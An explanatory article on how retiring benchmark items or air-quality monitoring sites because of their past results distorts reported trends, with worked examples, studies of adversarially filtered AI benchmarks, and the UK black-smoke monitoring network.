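# Selection bias from retiring benchmark items, red-team probes and monitoring sites because of their past results

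## How can retiring an item or a monitoring site distort a trend?

Selection bias arises when the cases someone measures differ systematically from the cases they want to describe. It can enter a time series even if every measurement is accurate, when the people who run the series change what they measure based on earlier results. Developers of AI models do this when they drop test questions that have become too easy or look broken. Agencies that monitor air pollution have also done it, by closing sites because of what those sites recorded.

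An AI benchmark is a collection of tasks that evaluators give to one model after another to compare their scores. An *item* is any task, question or probe with its own score, including a red-team probe, which is an attempt to get a model to do something harmful or forbidden. An air-quality network is a collection of monitoring sites that each record the concentration of a pollutant year after year. Each item or site samples one point of something far larger, such as all the programming work a model might face or all the air over a country, and gives a new result for each new model or year. The figure people quote is usually an average over these points.

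That average is calculated from a table of results. *Reducing Estimation Bias in Adaptively Changing Monitoring Networks with Preferential Site Selection* (Zidek, Shaddick and Taylor, 2014), a study prompted by the shrinking of the UK's smoke-monitoring network, gives the table one row for each date and one column for each possible site. For a benchmark, the rows are models in order of release and the columns are items. *A General Theory for Preferential Sampling in Environmental Networks* (Watson, Zidek and Shaddick, 2018) uses a companion table of the same shape, with a 1 wherever a site was running and a 0 wherever it was not, so each 0 marks a gap in the table of results.

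*Retirement* means removing an item, a benchmark or a monitoring site from a series that continues without it. In the table, a retired item is a column with entries down to some row and gaps below. The *surviving-set average* is the plain mean of the entries a row still has.

### A ten-item example

An invented benchmark has ten items. In year 1, the best model succeeds 90% of the time on each of four easy items, 50% on each of four medium items and 10% on each of two hard items, for a mean score of 58%. In year 2, a better model has three times the odds of success on every item. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they rise from 9 to 27 on the easy items (a 96.4% success rate), from 1 to 3 on the medium items (75%) and from 1/9 to 1/3 on the hard items (25%).

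Suppose that after year 1 the maintainers look at the four items at 90%, decide that these have little left to measure, and retire them. The table then looks like this (E for easy, M for medium, H for hard; all figures in per cent):

| | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | H1 | H2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 58.0 |
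| Year 2, easy items retired | – | – | – | – | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 58.3 |
| Year 2, all items kept | 96.4 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 73.6 |

The model improved on every item, but the published series rises only from 58.0% to 58.3%. A reader would conclude that progress had stopped. If all ten items had been kept, the series would have risen by 15.6 points.

Two changes almost cancelled out. The six remaining items had a year-1 mean of only 36.7%, so retiring the others lowered the mean by 21.3 points. The better model then raised the score on those six items by 21.7 points. A *matched comparison*, which uses only the items measured at both dates, excludes the effect of retirement and shows the improvement from 36.7% to 58.3%.

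The near-perfect cancellation is a coincidence of these numbers. If the maintainers had retired only two of the easy items, the year-2 average would have been 67.9%, and a bit under two thirds of the real gain would have remained visible. The distortion comes from using the scores to decide what to drop. If the maintainers had instead picked four items at random, the average could have moved up or down, but its expected value would still have been 73.6%.

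### Why people retire items and sites

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes seven grounds for withdrawing all or part of a benchmark: saturation, contamination of the training data, unbalanced answer classes, a high rate of labelling errors, tasks that no longer matter, assumptions that no longer hold, and drift in the meaning of a task or its labels. The list is explicitly non-exhaustive and omits low results and cost, both of which matter in practice.

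*Saturation* is the state in which leading models score so near the top that the scores no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) took 60 text benchmarks and compared the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the gap that measurement noise might produce. On its index, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation. That count depends on the index's settings. Varying them barely changed the ranking of the benchmarks, but more than half of the benchmarks changed category. The index can also be high when the top models have similar scores well below the maximum. Still, an item that every leading model solves costs money to run and gives almost no information about which model is better, so it is reasonable to drop it, as the maintainers did in the ten-item example.

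In air monitoring, the counterpart of a solved item is a site where the air is clean. The US Code of Federal Regulations lists the conditions under which regulators will approve a state's request to close a monitor. In FindLaw's text, current as of January 2025, one condition is that the monitor has met the national standard for five years and has less than a 10% chance of exceeding 80% of that standard in the next three, based on its past levels, trends and variability. Another applies to a monitor that has consistently read lower than a second one in the same county for five years. Both conditions come with further requirements and neither requires closure, but they make a history of low readings a recognised ground for it.

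With benchmarks, low results raise a different suspicion, that the item is broken. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems drawn from public code repositories, each with automatic tests that decide whether a model's fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. Experienced engineers reviewed the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and found material faults in 59.4% of them, often tests that reject correct solutions. Reviewing the problems a model fails is a sensible way to find tests that are too strict, but it will tend to miss tests that are too lenient, because models tend to pass those problems. An evaluator who removed only the faulty problems found this way would be removing low-scoring items, so the average would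 tend to rise, the opposite of what happened in the ten-item example.

Leakage means that the items or their answers have ended up in models' training data. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human-written fix, or details of the problem statement word for word, for at least some SWE-bench Verified tasks. It also found evidence that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it. So retiring items for leakage is also linked to the scores, even if nobody looks at the scores when choosing which items to retire.

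Retiring items or sites because of cost looks least likely to distort a trend. Watson and colleagues include budget constraints among the influences on which monitoring sites run in a given year. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation runs 484 of the 500 problems, the ones it has validated on its own infrastructure. That choice has no obvious connection with model performance, though problems that are hard to run could also be hard to solve.

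Commercial interest affects the retirement of whole benchmarks rather than single items. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that AI companies have little incentive to withdraw a benchmark on which their models look superior. If so, results influence which benchmarks are kept as well as which are retired.

### Preferential sampling

Statisticians call sampling *preferential* when the choice of where to measure depends on the quantity under study. The standard reference is *Geostatistical inference under preferential sampling* (Diggle, Menezes and Su, 2010). Geostatistics uses measurements from a limited number of places to study quantities that vary continuously over a region, such as ore grade or pollutant level. The paper defines sampling as preferential when the process that determines the locations and the process under study are stochastically dependent.

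In symbols, let S stand for the field, meaning the value of the quantity at every point of the region. Let X stand for the locations where someone measures it, and let square brackets mean "the probability distribution of". Sampling is preferential whenever

[S, X] ≠ [S][X],

that is, whenever the joint distribution of field and locations is not the product of the two separate distributions. If the two sides were equal, a map of the monitors with the readings blanked out would give no clue to where the pollution is high. The definition remains in use. Hsiao (2025), in *Statistical approaches for understanding and addressing preferential sampling in model-based geostatistics*, works from it and describes the understanding of how traditional methods perform under preferential sampling as still limited.

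Uneven sampling makes predictions less precise, but bias comes from preferential sampling, in which the locations of the measuring points depend on the values being measured. Diggle and colleagues showed this in a simulation. They generated random fields with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.2, placed 100 measuring points on each, and used a standard method to predict the value at one fixed spot near the centre. When the points were scattered at random, the average error over 500 runs was indistinguishable from zero. When the points clustered where the field was high, the predictions were about 1 unit too high on average. When the researchers kept the clustered points but measured a second, unrelated field there, the average error was again indistinguishable from zero, although individual predictions were less precise than with random points.

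They do not count sampling as preferential if locations and field are related only because both depend on some recorded variable, since an analyst can adjust for that variable. The benchmark equivalent would be a rule that retires items by age alone, with the age of every item on record. If older items are also easier, a plain average of the surviving items will still mislead because it ignores age.

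Their real data come from surveys of lead in moss across Galicia, in northern Spain, conducted in 1997 and 2000. The first survey used 63 locations, placed more densely where researchers expected lead levels to change sharply over short distances. The second used 132 locations on a nearly regular grid. The mean concentration fell from 4.72 to 2.15 micrograms per gram. The air might have become cleaner, or the first survey might have sampled more heavily near sources of pollution.

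Diggle and colleagues fitted a joint model to both surveys and concluded that a substantial fall was real. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated mean fell from 1.52 to 0.76, close to the raw change from 1.44 to 0.66. To their surprise, the 1997 locations were biased towards lower lead levels, even though the heavily sampled north is the more industrial half. They noted that this result depends on letting the true mean differ between the two years. A model with a single mean for both would have led to the opposite conclusion, that the 1997 locations were biased towards polluted places. When the measuring points change between two dates, the data alone may not be enough to separate a real change from the effect of choosing different points.

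Retirement adds a time dimension, and in one respect it fits the definition better than the original geostatistical setting does. The 2010 model lets the locations depend directly on the true field. As Watson and colleagues recount, the statistician Philip Dawid objected that real designers cannot choose sites this way, because they do not know the field until the monitors are running. The model could still be used to analyse the effects of selection after the fact. But someone who closes an existing site or drops an existing item already has years of its results. The framework of Zidek and colleagues therefore lets the chance of selecting a site at each date depend on readings from earlier dates.

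The *retention probability* of an item or site is the chance that it stays in use, given its history. In the ten-item example, it is 0 for the easy items and 1 for the rest. The maintainers chose which items to retire without seeing any year-2 scores, but their choice is still correlated with those scores because items that are easy in year 1 are still easy in year 2.

### Three things a trend can describe

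The size of the bias depends on the *target population*, the full set of items or sites that the average is meant to describe. So far the target population has been all ten items, so the 15.6-point gain has counted as the truth and 58.3% as the distorted figure. Watson and colleagues work with two target populations for the same monitoring data. One is all the sites that ever operated. The other is the whole of Great Britain, represented by a grid of imaginary sites about 5 kilometres apart. A set of monitors could represent the first well and the second badly. They add that a network well designed for one purpose, such as catching breaches of a legal limit, can amount to preferential sampling when someone uses its data for another, such as estimating the effects of pollution on health.

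*New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a similar distinction for AI evaluation. It separates *benchmark accuracy*, the performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, the performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two AI systems can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy carry extra uncertainty about which questions ended up in the benchmark. The statistical models that NIST recommends also estimate a latent capability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question. This suggests three possible targets for a trend, where the universe of questions may change over time.

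The average on the original items rose from 58.0% to 73.6%, but the surviving-set average shows almost none of this rise. The matched comparison overstates it, giving 21.7 points instead of 15.6, because the retired items had the least room to improve.

Another target is the average on a changing population of tasks, such as the work that users bring to a model each year. Suppose that by year 2 users had stopped bringing easy tasks, and that their remaining work had the same mix as the six survivors. Then 58.3% would be the correct figure. Users would see the model fail about as often as before, because they had moved on to harder work as fast as it improved. San Joaquin and colleagues use this logic in one of their arguments for retirement. They mention a large benchmark that gives as much weight to making words out of a bag of letters as to causal reasoning, and suggest that the word-making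 task may be obsolete for developing reasoning models. If the target is the work that matters now, dropping such a task brings the average closer to it. But this defence needs evidence about what users do, because people may still need a task that maintainers found too easy.

The remaining target is an underlying ability. Item response theory, a family of statistical models for test results, estimates it jointly with the difficulty of the items. In the ten-item example, the gain in ability is a tripling of the odds of a correct answer, which adds 1.10 to their natural logarithm. That gain amounts to 6.4 percentage points on an easy item, 25 on a medium one and 15 on a hard one, so the average gain in percentage points depends on which items are included. On the log-odds scale the gain is the same for every item, and the six surviving items are enough to find it. This works because the odds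 in the example improve by the same factor on every item. If the new model had tripled its odds on programming items but kept the same odds on history items, no single number would describe its progress, and the estimate would again depend on which items the maintainers had kept.

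## Which way does the bias run?

In the ten-item example, retiring the easy items hid almost all of a real improvement. Retiring different items, or the same items for a different reason, can exaggerate an improvement or make one appear where there was none. The direction of the bias depends on the retired items' scores when they were retired and on how fast those scores would have risen afterwards.

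Let r be the share of items that the maintainers retire. Then

change in the surviving-set average = survivors' gain + r × (survivors' old mean − retired items' old mean).

The last term is the effect of changing the mix of items, and it is present even if the same model takes the test twice. It is negative when scores on the retired items were higher than on the rest, and positive when they were lower. For the easy items, it was 0.4 × (36.7 − 90) = −21.3 points.

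A matched comparison leaves out the changed mix, but it still describes only the survivors. Its error, measured against the full set, is

matched gain − full-set gain = r × (survivors' gain − retired items' gain).

The easy items could gain only 6.4 points, so the matched comparison came out 0.4 × (21.7 − 6.4) = 6.1 points too high.

### Easy items, hard items and harder replacements

Here are three things the maintainers might do after year 1, with the same improved model in year 2 each time (all figures in percentage points):

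| Action after year 1 | Year-1 mean | Year-2 mean | Published change | Matched gain | Gain on the original ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retire the four easy items | 58.0 | 58.3 | +0.3 | +21.7 | +15.6 |
| Retire the two hard items | 58.0 | 85.7 | +27.7 | +15.7 | +15.6 |
| Replace the four easy items with new ones at 25% | 58.0 | 45.0 | −13.0 | +21.7 | +15.6 |

If maintainers retire the hard items because they suspect those items are flawed, the mean rises from 58% to 70% before any model has improved, and the published series then shows almost twice the real gain. The matched comparison, from 70% to 85.7%, is about right, but only because the hard items happened to gain 15 points, close to the survivors' average gain.

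Suppose a third model, a year later, triples the odds of success again. The hard items would rise from 25% to 50%, while the easy ones would gain only about 2 points. The average gain would be 11.9 points across all ten items but only 8.7 across the eight survivors. If the maintainers had retired the easy items instead, the average gain across the six survivors would be 18.3 points. A matched comparison overstates progress when the retired items had little room to improve, and understates it when they were about to improve a lot.

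In *STaD* (2026), researchers filtered three test sets and ran the same small language model, Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, on the original and filtered versions. Its score rose from 88.85% to 91.24% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 36.63% to 46.44% on the harder Math-Hard. The published counts imply that the model had solved only 22.9% of the 551 problems removed from Math-Hard. The researchers interpret the higher scores as a sign that the removed problems were disproportionately ambiguous or noisy, rather than systematically harder. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because models fail both ambiguous and hard problems. Either way, a series of results that switched to the filtered Math-Hard would show a gain of almost 10 points even if the model hadn't changed.

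Removing items that every model solves has a milder effect on the leaders. If such items make up a share q of the benchmark, removing them lowers a score s by q(1 − s)/(1 − q). With q at 10%, a model at 95% loses 0.6 points and a model at 50% loses 5.6. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a study of exam questions and everyday knowledge about Taiwan, removing the all-correct items moved the top scores by only 0.6–3.0%. The ranking stays the same, but the gaps between models widen, so a weak old model and a strong new one would look further apart on the pruned benchmark.

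Replacing the easy items makes the improvement look like a decline. *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*, by Cameron R. Wolfe, describes a change of this kind in MMLU-Pro, a revision of the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. Its developers removed 5,886 questions that most of a pool of eight models had answered correctly, then added harder ones. Few readers would mistake a score on a renamed benchmark for a continuation of the old series, but the mistake is more likely if the name stays the same.

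In the invented case, running the year-1 model on the new version would show the improvement. If its odds of success on the new items were also a third of the later model's, it would succeed on 10% of them and score 26% overall, so the gain would be 19 points. The gain is 15.6 points on the original ten items and 21.7 points on the six that both versions share, and each of the three figures is correct for its own set of items.

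### Retiring items on a noisy score

These calculations treat an item's score as the model's true success rate on it. But evaluators usually see only a few attempts, and a language model's output is normally partly random, to a degree that depends on a setting called temperature. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) explains that at a temperature above zero, a model may generally pass an item on one attempt and fail it on another. Evaluators therefore often repeat small tests. In autumn 2025 the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite ranking of models, ran the 30 questions of the mathematics test AIME25 ten times, but the roughly 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro only once.

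If a model has a true 50% chance of success on each of 1,600 items and tries each one four times, it will pass about 100 of them on all four tries by luck alone. The maintainers conclude that it has solved these 100 and retire them. On the remaining 1,500, the model passed 2,800 of its 6,000 attempts, or 46.7%. If someone reruns the same model on those 1,500 items, its expected score is 50%, a rise of 3.3 points with no change in the model.

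This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of units selected for extreme scores on a noisy measure to score less extremely when measured again. The maintainers removed the items on which the model had been luckiest, so its results on the remaining items reflected more bad luck than good. That bad luck does not carry over to the next run. A matched comparison does not remove the bias, because both averages already cover the same 1,500 items.

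If the maintainers instead retire the items that the model failed on all four tries, the model averages 53.3% on the remaining items in that round and 50% on the rerun, a false decline. The error is largest when maintainers select items based on a single try. If they keep only the items that the model failed, it scores 0% on them by construction, then 50% on the rerun. The error shrinks quickly with more tries. When maintainers retire only the items passed on every try, the model's initial score on the remaining items is 33.3% with two tries per item and 49.8% with eight.

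In some settings, results vary so little between reruns that there is little regression to the mean. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested tool-calling models at temperature zero, and only 0.7% to 2.7% of items ever changed result between reruns. An item that failed once would almost always fail again. Rewording the prompts moved results by roughly 11 to 58 times the variation between reruns, so items selected for failure under one prompt could still show a false recovery when evaluators change the wording.

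Failures can also persist on retesting because the answer key is wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) picked out the 1,892 images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that 66 image classifiers all got wrong. When the classifiers saw eight new random crops, they predicted the official label for only 0.7% of these images. Most of these images turned out to be mislabelled.

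*Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared successive model versions in the Llama and Qwen families and found that accuracy mostly rose on items where it started low and mostly fell on items where it started high. Retiring the high-accuracy items would therefore have removed many of the losses and left many of the gains. Part of the pattern arises because accuracy that starts near 0% has almost no room to fall. Regression to the mean does not explain all of the changes, since the new Llama got worse at physics and better at law, while the new Qwen did the opposite.

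### Filtering against one model

Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each solve 80 of 100 items, and the maintainers keep only the 20 that A failed. On the answers already recorded, A now scores 0%. B scores about 80% if its failures are unrelated to A's, 50% if it also failed half of those 20 items, and 0% if it failed all of them. B's score on the filtered benchmark therefore reflects how much its mistakes differ from A's. If A is last year's leader, a new model that is no better but fails different items would look like an improvement.

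In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this on four English-language benchmarks and 18 language models that are small by today's standards. MNLI and SNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

Their filter adapted an algorithm called AFLite. They gave one model, the *adversary*, a limited amount of training on the task and used it to turn every item into a list of numbers. They then trained many simple classifiers on random portions of the training data, using only those numbers. If enough classifiers predicted an item's label correctly, the researchers counted the item as easy and removed it. They repeated the process with new classifiers until few items dropped out. In most cases, the first round removed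 more than half of the evaluation set. They never trained the classifiers on evaluation items, and they trained the copies of the models that took the filtered tests separately from the copies that did the filtering.

Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but after filtering with the strongest adversary, no model exceeded 45%, slightly above chance. The weakest models sometimes did slightly better as the adversary got stronger. Filtering with a strong model can therefore narrow the gap between the scores of weak and strong models, which would hide past progress if someone scored old and new models on the filtered set.

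The ranking of models also changed from one adversary to the next. Phang and colleagues suggest that close scores explain part of this, since a few items are enough to change the order when all the models score between 35% and 45%. But when they filtered a benchmark with a model and then tested the same model on it, all but the weakest models fell several places and none rose. Close scores cannot easily explain that, because random reshuffling would have moved some models up.

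A smaller comparison pointed the same way. People wrote the questions in the ANLI benchmark to defeat a chosen model. In the two rounds aimed at RoBERTa-Large, that model scored markedly below chance, while most others scored at about chance.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to keeping only the items a model fails, because this can remove all coverage of skills that the task needs but the model has already mastered. A later model that lost one of those skills would lose no points. They also argue that the method rewards developers for making models that differ from the filtering model without being better. For example, a developer could avoid the filtering model's training data so that the new model makes different mistakes. Filtering quickly produces a test with room for improvement, but this does not make the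 test a valid measure of the original task.

More recent tests partly support this. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) filtered 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. He wanted to remove those that a model could answer from the options alone. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and dropped any question it answered correctly at least five times. On the 8,128 remaining questions, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still scored 51.5% on them.

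Ovcharov also checked whether filtering lowered scores more for models that resembled the filter, Haiku. The more often a model's guesses agreed with Haiku's, the larger the difference between its scores on dropped and kept items. The correlation was 0.892 across twelve models, but it fell to 0.577 without one model that answered "A" to 92% of the questions.

The result is less clear when the models see the question, as in an ordinary test. On a sample of 600 items, Haiku scored 80.5% on the dropped items and 57.5% on the kept ones, a difference of 23 points. The difference was 27 points for Gemma 3 12B, which is from another company. GPT-5.6 scored about 96% on both sets. So the filter lowered the ordinary scores of several weaker models about as much as Haiku's, and it widened the gap between them and the strongest model.

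The penalty is extreme in image benchmarks that kept only one model's failures. Guo ranked 103 classifiers on ImageNet-Hard, whose makers kept images that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified in all 324 crops. CLIP came last, behind even AlexNet, a network from 2012. ResNet-50 came last on ImageNet-A, which its makers filtered with ResNet-50 classifiers. Correcting labels throughout ImageNet-Hard moved CLIP only from 103rd to 98th, so wrong labels explain little of its low rank.

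Some filters distort the ranking less. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) applied AFLite to TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but used a general-purpose text encoder to represent the answers. Rank correlations with the original ordering were between 0.91 and 0.98. Filtering on general features of the text may avoid penalizing one model in particular, as selecting the items it failed does.

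When a model writes items rather than rejecting them, the usual worry is that it will have an advantage. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Japanese medical models, treats such an advantage as a risk even when models only help filter the items. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which uses models to generate tests of secure programming, found no systematic bias for or against the models that built them. A second set of tests, built by entirely different models, ranked the evaluated models similarly, with a correlation above 0.9.

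Many benchmark makers now use several models to filter items. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) kept the groups of tasks with the lowest average scores from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. *ARCH-B* (2026) started with 2,200 candidate questions and took forward the 1,013 that at most half of four models answered correctly. Based on the published counts, those four models averaged only 36.4% on the smaller pool, because the rule excluded any question that three or four of them got right. Filtering with several models spreads the penalty among them, but it can still favor a model that makes different mistakes.

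### Wrong answer keys among the failures

A filter that keeps the items a model fails also keeps items with wrong answer keys, because a competent model will usually fail those. Their share of the kept items grows as the model improves. Suppose that 5 of 100 items have a wrong key and that a model always fails them. If it solves 80% of the 95 sound items, it fails 19 of those, and about a fifth of its 24 failures have a wrong key. If it solves 95% of the sound items, it fails fewer than 5 of them, and just over half of its failures have a wrong key.

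Guo measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which a later team had relabelled by hand. By the new labels, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong overall, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers failed. Keeping only the images that every classifier failed retained about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images and less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. A second relabelling, which agrees with the first on 86% of images, put the error rate at 15.7% overall and 69% among the failures.

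Human checking may prevent the build-up. People selected clear images for ImageNet-A after the filtering. One volunteer then labelled a sample of 200 images and marked 60 as unclear. Of the rest, 10% had wrong labels, no more than in ImageNet as a whole, though the sample was small. For harder subjects, checking needs experts. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that, in a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, 16 reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Guo lists this benchmark among those whose questions all current models had to fail. When it appeared, the text-only scores published in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) ranged from 2.3% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini. These scores were low partly because of how the questions were chosen.

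Wrong answer keys lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. If maintainers repeatedly replace solved items with ones that current models fail, without checking the answer keys, this maximum can fall with each revision. Progress will then seem to slow even if models continue to improve at the same rate.

### Auditing only the failures

Checking the answers can introduce a bias of its own if the auditors look only at failures. Suppose that a model takes a 500-item test and the automatic grader passes 400 of its answers, for a score of 80%. The grader has wrongly accepted 80 of those 400 and wrongly rejected 50 of the other 100. Auditors could respond in several ways:

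| Response | Items left | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the grades alone | 500 | 400 | 80.0% |
| Remove the 50 wrong rejections | 450 | 400 | 88.9% |
| Remove all 130 misgraded items | 370 | 320 | 86.5% |
| Correct only the 50 wrong rejections | 500 | 450 | 90.0% |
| Correct all 130 grades | 500 | 370 | 74.0% |

The true score is 74%, so the original grading was already 6 points too high. An audit that removes only wrong rejections makes the error larger, because every correction raises the score. If the scores from before and after the audit appear in the same series, the unchanged model seems to gain 8.9 points.

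Checking the passes as well helps little if the auditors then remove every misgraded item. Every remaining grade is correct, but the score is still 86.5%, which is too high because the model had actually solved only 50 of the 130 removed items (38.5%). To recover the true score, the auditors have to correct the grades and keep the items, which may be impossible if an item is too ambiguous to have a correct answer.

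The size of the error depends on how many passes are wrong, which nobody can learn from the failures. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites work in which extra tests exposed incorrect software fixes that SWE-bench, the parent of SWE-bench Verified, had accepted. Wrong passes may still be rare. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions from documents, people checked 25 passes that an automatic second opinion had also accepted and found no mistakes. With a sample that small, finding none is consistent with a rate of wrong passes up to about 13%. In the same audit, a matching rule that accepted more ways of writing an answer changed 46 results, all from wrong to right, because a rule that only adds acceptable answers can't change a result in the other direction.

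Guo's work on ImageNet-Hard shows how much this asymmetry can matter. When he added the correct labels to the accepted answers but still gave credit for the original ones, the best model's score rose by 8.0 points. He then accepted only labels for objects that the human annotators had found, and excluded images that contained none of ImageNet's categories. The same model's score then rose by just 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. It gained credit for 26% of its former errors and lost credit for 13% of its former successes, but it had nearly twice as many successes as errors, so the gains and losses almost cancelled.

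An audit of one model's failures can also favour that model over others. The audit finds items where the grader wrongly rejected that model's answers, but misses items where the grader wrongly rejected only other models' answers. Every correction then benefits the audited model, but benefits another model only if the grader had also wrongly rejected its answer to the same item. Filtering against a model has the opposite effect, because the maintainers keep the items it failed and its score falls.

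Removing leaked items should lower a model's score, because it targets passes that the model may not have earned. Suppose that half of a 1,000-item test has leaked, and that a model passes every leaked item but only half of the others. It scores 75%, but would score 50% without leakage. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) reports a detection method that missed about 14% of leaked items when set to wrongly flag 10% of clean ones. At those rates, 70 leaked and 450 clean items would remain. If the wrongly flagged items were a random selection of the clean ones, the model would score 56.7%, which is still too high. If the model had passed all of the wrongly flagged items, it would score 51.9%, which is closer to 50% only because losing those passes would partly offset the leaked items that were missed.

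## How did air-quality networks come to keep their more polluted sites?

The UK's measurements of black smoke, a form of fine soot, show how a series of reasonable site closures can distort a trend. After severe smogs, the UK passed its first Clean Air Act in 1956. Defra, the UK's environment department, says in its *Brief history* that the country set up the world's first co-ordinated national air pollution network in 1961, with around 1,200 sites measuring black smoke and sulphur dioxide. An operators' manual in Defra's archive gives the network's purpose as monitoring the Act's progress.

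Watson and colleagues count 800 sites in 1962 and a peak of 1,275 in 1971, followed by a long contraction. Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament, puts the number at 258 in March 1992. The table shows the number of sites and the average of their readings, in micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³), as Watson and colleagues report them:

| Year | Sites | Average black smoke (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|
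| 1966 | 1,159 | 80 |
| 1976 | 1,235 | 31 |
| 1986 | 563 | 19 |
| 1996 | 225 | 9 |
| 2006 | 65 | 5 |

Between 1966 and 1996 the average fell by 89% and the number of sites fell by 81%. Each figure in the last column is an average over only the sites still operating at the time, so closures could account for part of the change from one row to the next.

### From representative towns to legal limits

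The network originally included more than pollution hot spots. *Preferential sampling in long term monitoring of air pollution* (Shaddick and Zidek, 2012) describes how its planners graded towns as high, moderate or low on three factors: coal burned in homes, coal burned by industry, and how easily the local landscape trapped smoke. They then chose locations within the resulting categories by region and population size. They also asked local authorities to place a second monitor as far as possible from sources of pollution, to record background levels.

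This network was designed to include clean places, but it was far from a uniform sample of the country. Watson and colleagues note that it had few sites in northern Scotland, Wales and Cornwall, where they would expect little smoke.

In 1980 a European directive set limits for smoke and sulphur dioxide, and the UK began to use the network to check compliance. Soon afterwards it closed almost half the sites. Shaddick and Zidek date this reorganisation to 1981 and Watson and colleagues to 1982, perhaps because the measurement year ran from April to March. Shaddick and Zidek attribute it to the fall in urban smoke and the network's need to comply with the directive.

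By then, few sites were close to the directive's limit of 68 µg/m³. Zidek and colleagues studied 624 sites that were running in 1970 and had at least five measurements over the next 25 years. In 1972, about 21% of those still operating exceeded the limit, but from 1982 onwards none did. Most of the network was no longer needed for checking compliance.

### How the permanent sites differed

Shaddick and Zidek looked for preferential sampling in annual averages from 1966 to 1996, using only sites with readings on at least 273 days in a year. This left 1,466 sites, of which 35 ran for the whole period. They compared these permanent sites with the other 1,431.

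Their statistical model predicted the logarithm of each site's concentration from the year, its square, whether the site was urban or rural, and whether it was permanent. It also gave each site its own level and rate of decline, with similar values for neighbouring sites. The permanent sites had readings 13% higher than the others. The paper reports a 95% interval of 4–24%, but its printed coefficients imply 4–21%. The journal version, Shaddick and Zidek (2014), *A case study in preferential sampling*, also concludes that the results support preferential sampling.

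The 13% compares sites that ran for the whole period with all the others, which include most of the about 200 sites still running in the mid-1990s, so it is not exactly the difference between retained and closed sites. Zidek and colleagues say at one point that only 35 sites were still operating in the mid-1990s, but this matches the number that ran throughout. They report that the sites that closed had lower concentrations than those that remained, and that the few that opened had higher ones. Both changes raise the average across the operating sites.

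The evidence that permanent and other sites declined at different rates is stronger than the evidence for a constant gap between them. Shaddick and Zidek compared models using a score that falls with better fit and rises with complexity, so lower is better. Adding a constant difference between the two groups barely changed the score, from 1,823.2 to 1,823.8. Also letting the groups decline at different rates reduced it to 1,786.6.

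The printed coefficients imply that the permanent sites began 13% above the others, and that the gap narrowed to about 9% after eight years, then widened to roughly 40% after thirty. This assumes that the model counts time in years from the start of the study, as its estimated starting level suggests. The last figure is approximate because the coefficients are rounded. The gap may have widened because officials kept the sites where smoke was slowest to clear.

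### How much of the decline was hidden?

If a network's average were 13% too high every year, it would still show the correct percentage decline. The decline is distorted when the selection of sites changes over time, as it did here. Watson and colleagues estimated the concentration at all 1,466 sites in every year, including years when a site was not running. The operating sites were less polluted on average than the full set until about 1980, but more polluted after the 1982 redesign. The average across operating sites therefore started too low and ended too high, which made the decline look smaller than it was.

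The first half of that comparison needs some caution because most of the sites not running in 1966 had yet to open, and their values for that year are projected backwards from later readings. But the switch in 1982 fits the simpler observation that the longest-lasting sites tended to have the highest readings.

For a rough estimate of the effect, assume that the 1966 average of 80 µg/m³ was correct for the full set of sites and that the sites left in 1996 read 13% above the full set's average. The 1996 average should then have been 8 µg/m³ rather than 9, and the decline 90% rather than 89%. If the surviving sites read 40% too high, the correct average would be 6.4 µg/m³ and the decline 92%. Zidek and colleagues weighted the surviving sites and estimated a much larger correction for 1996, from 9.8 to 1.1 µg/m³, but that result depends on further assumptions about how officials chose which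 sites to close.

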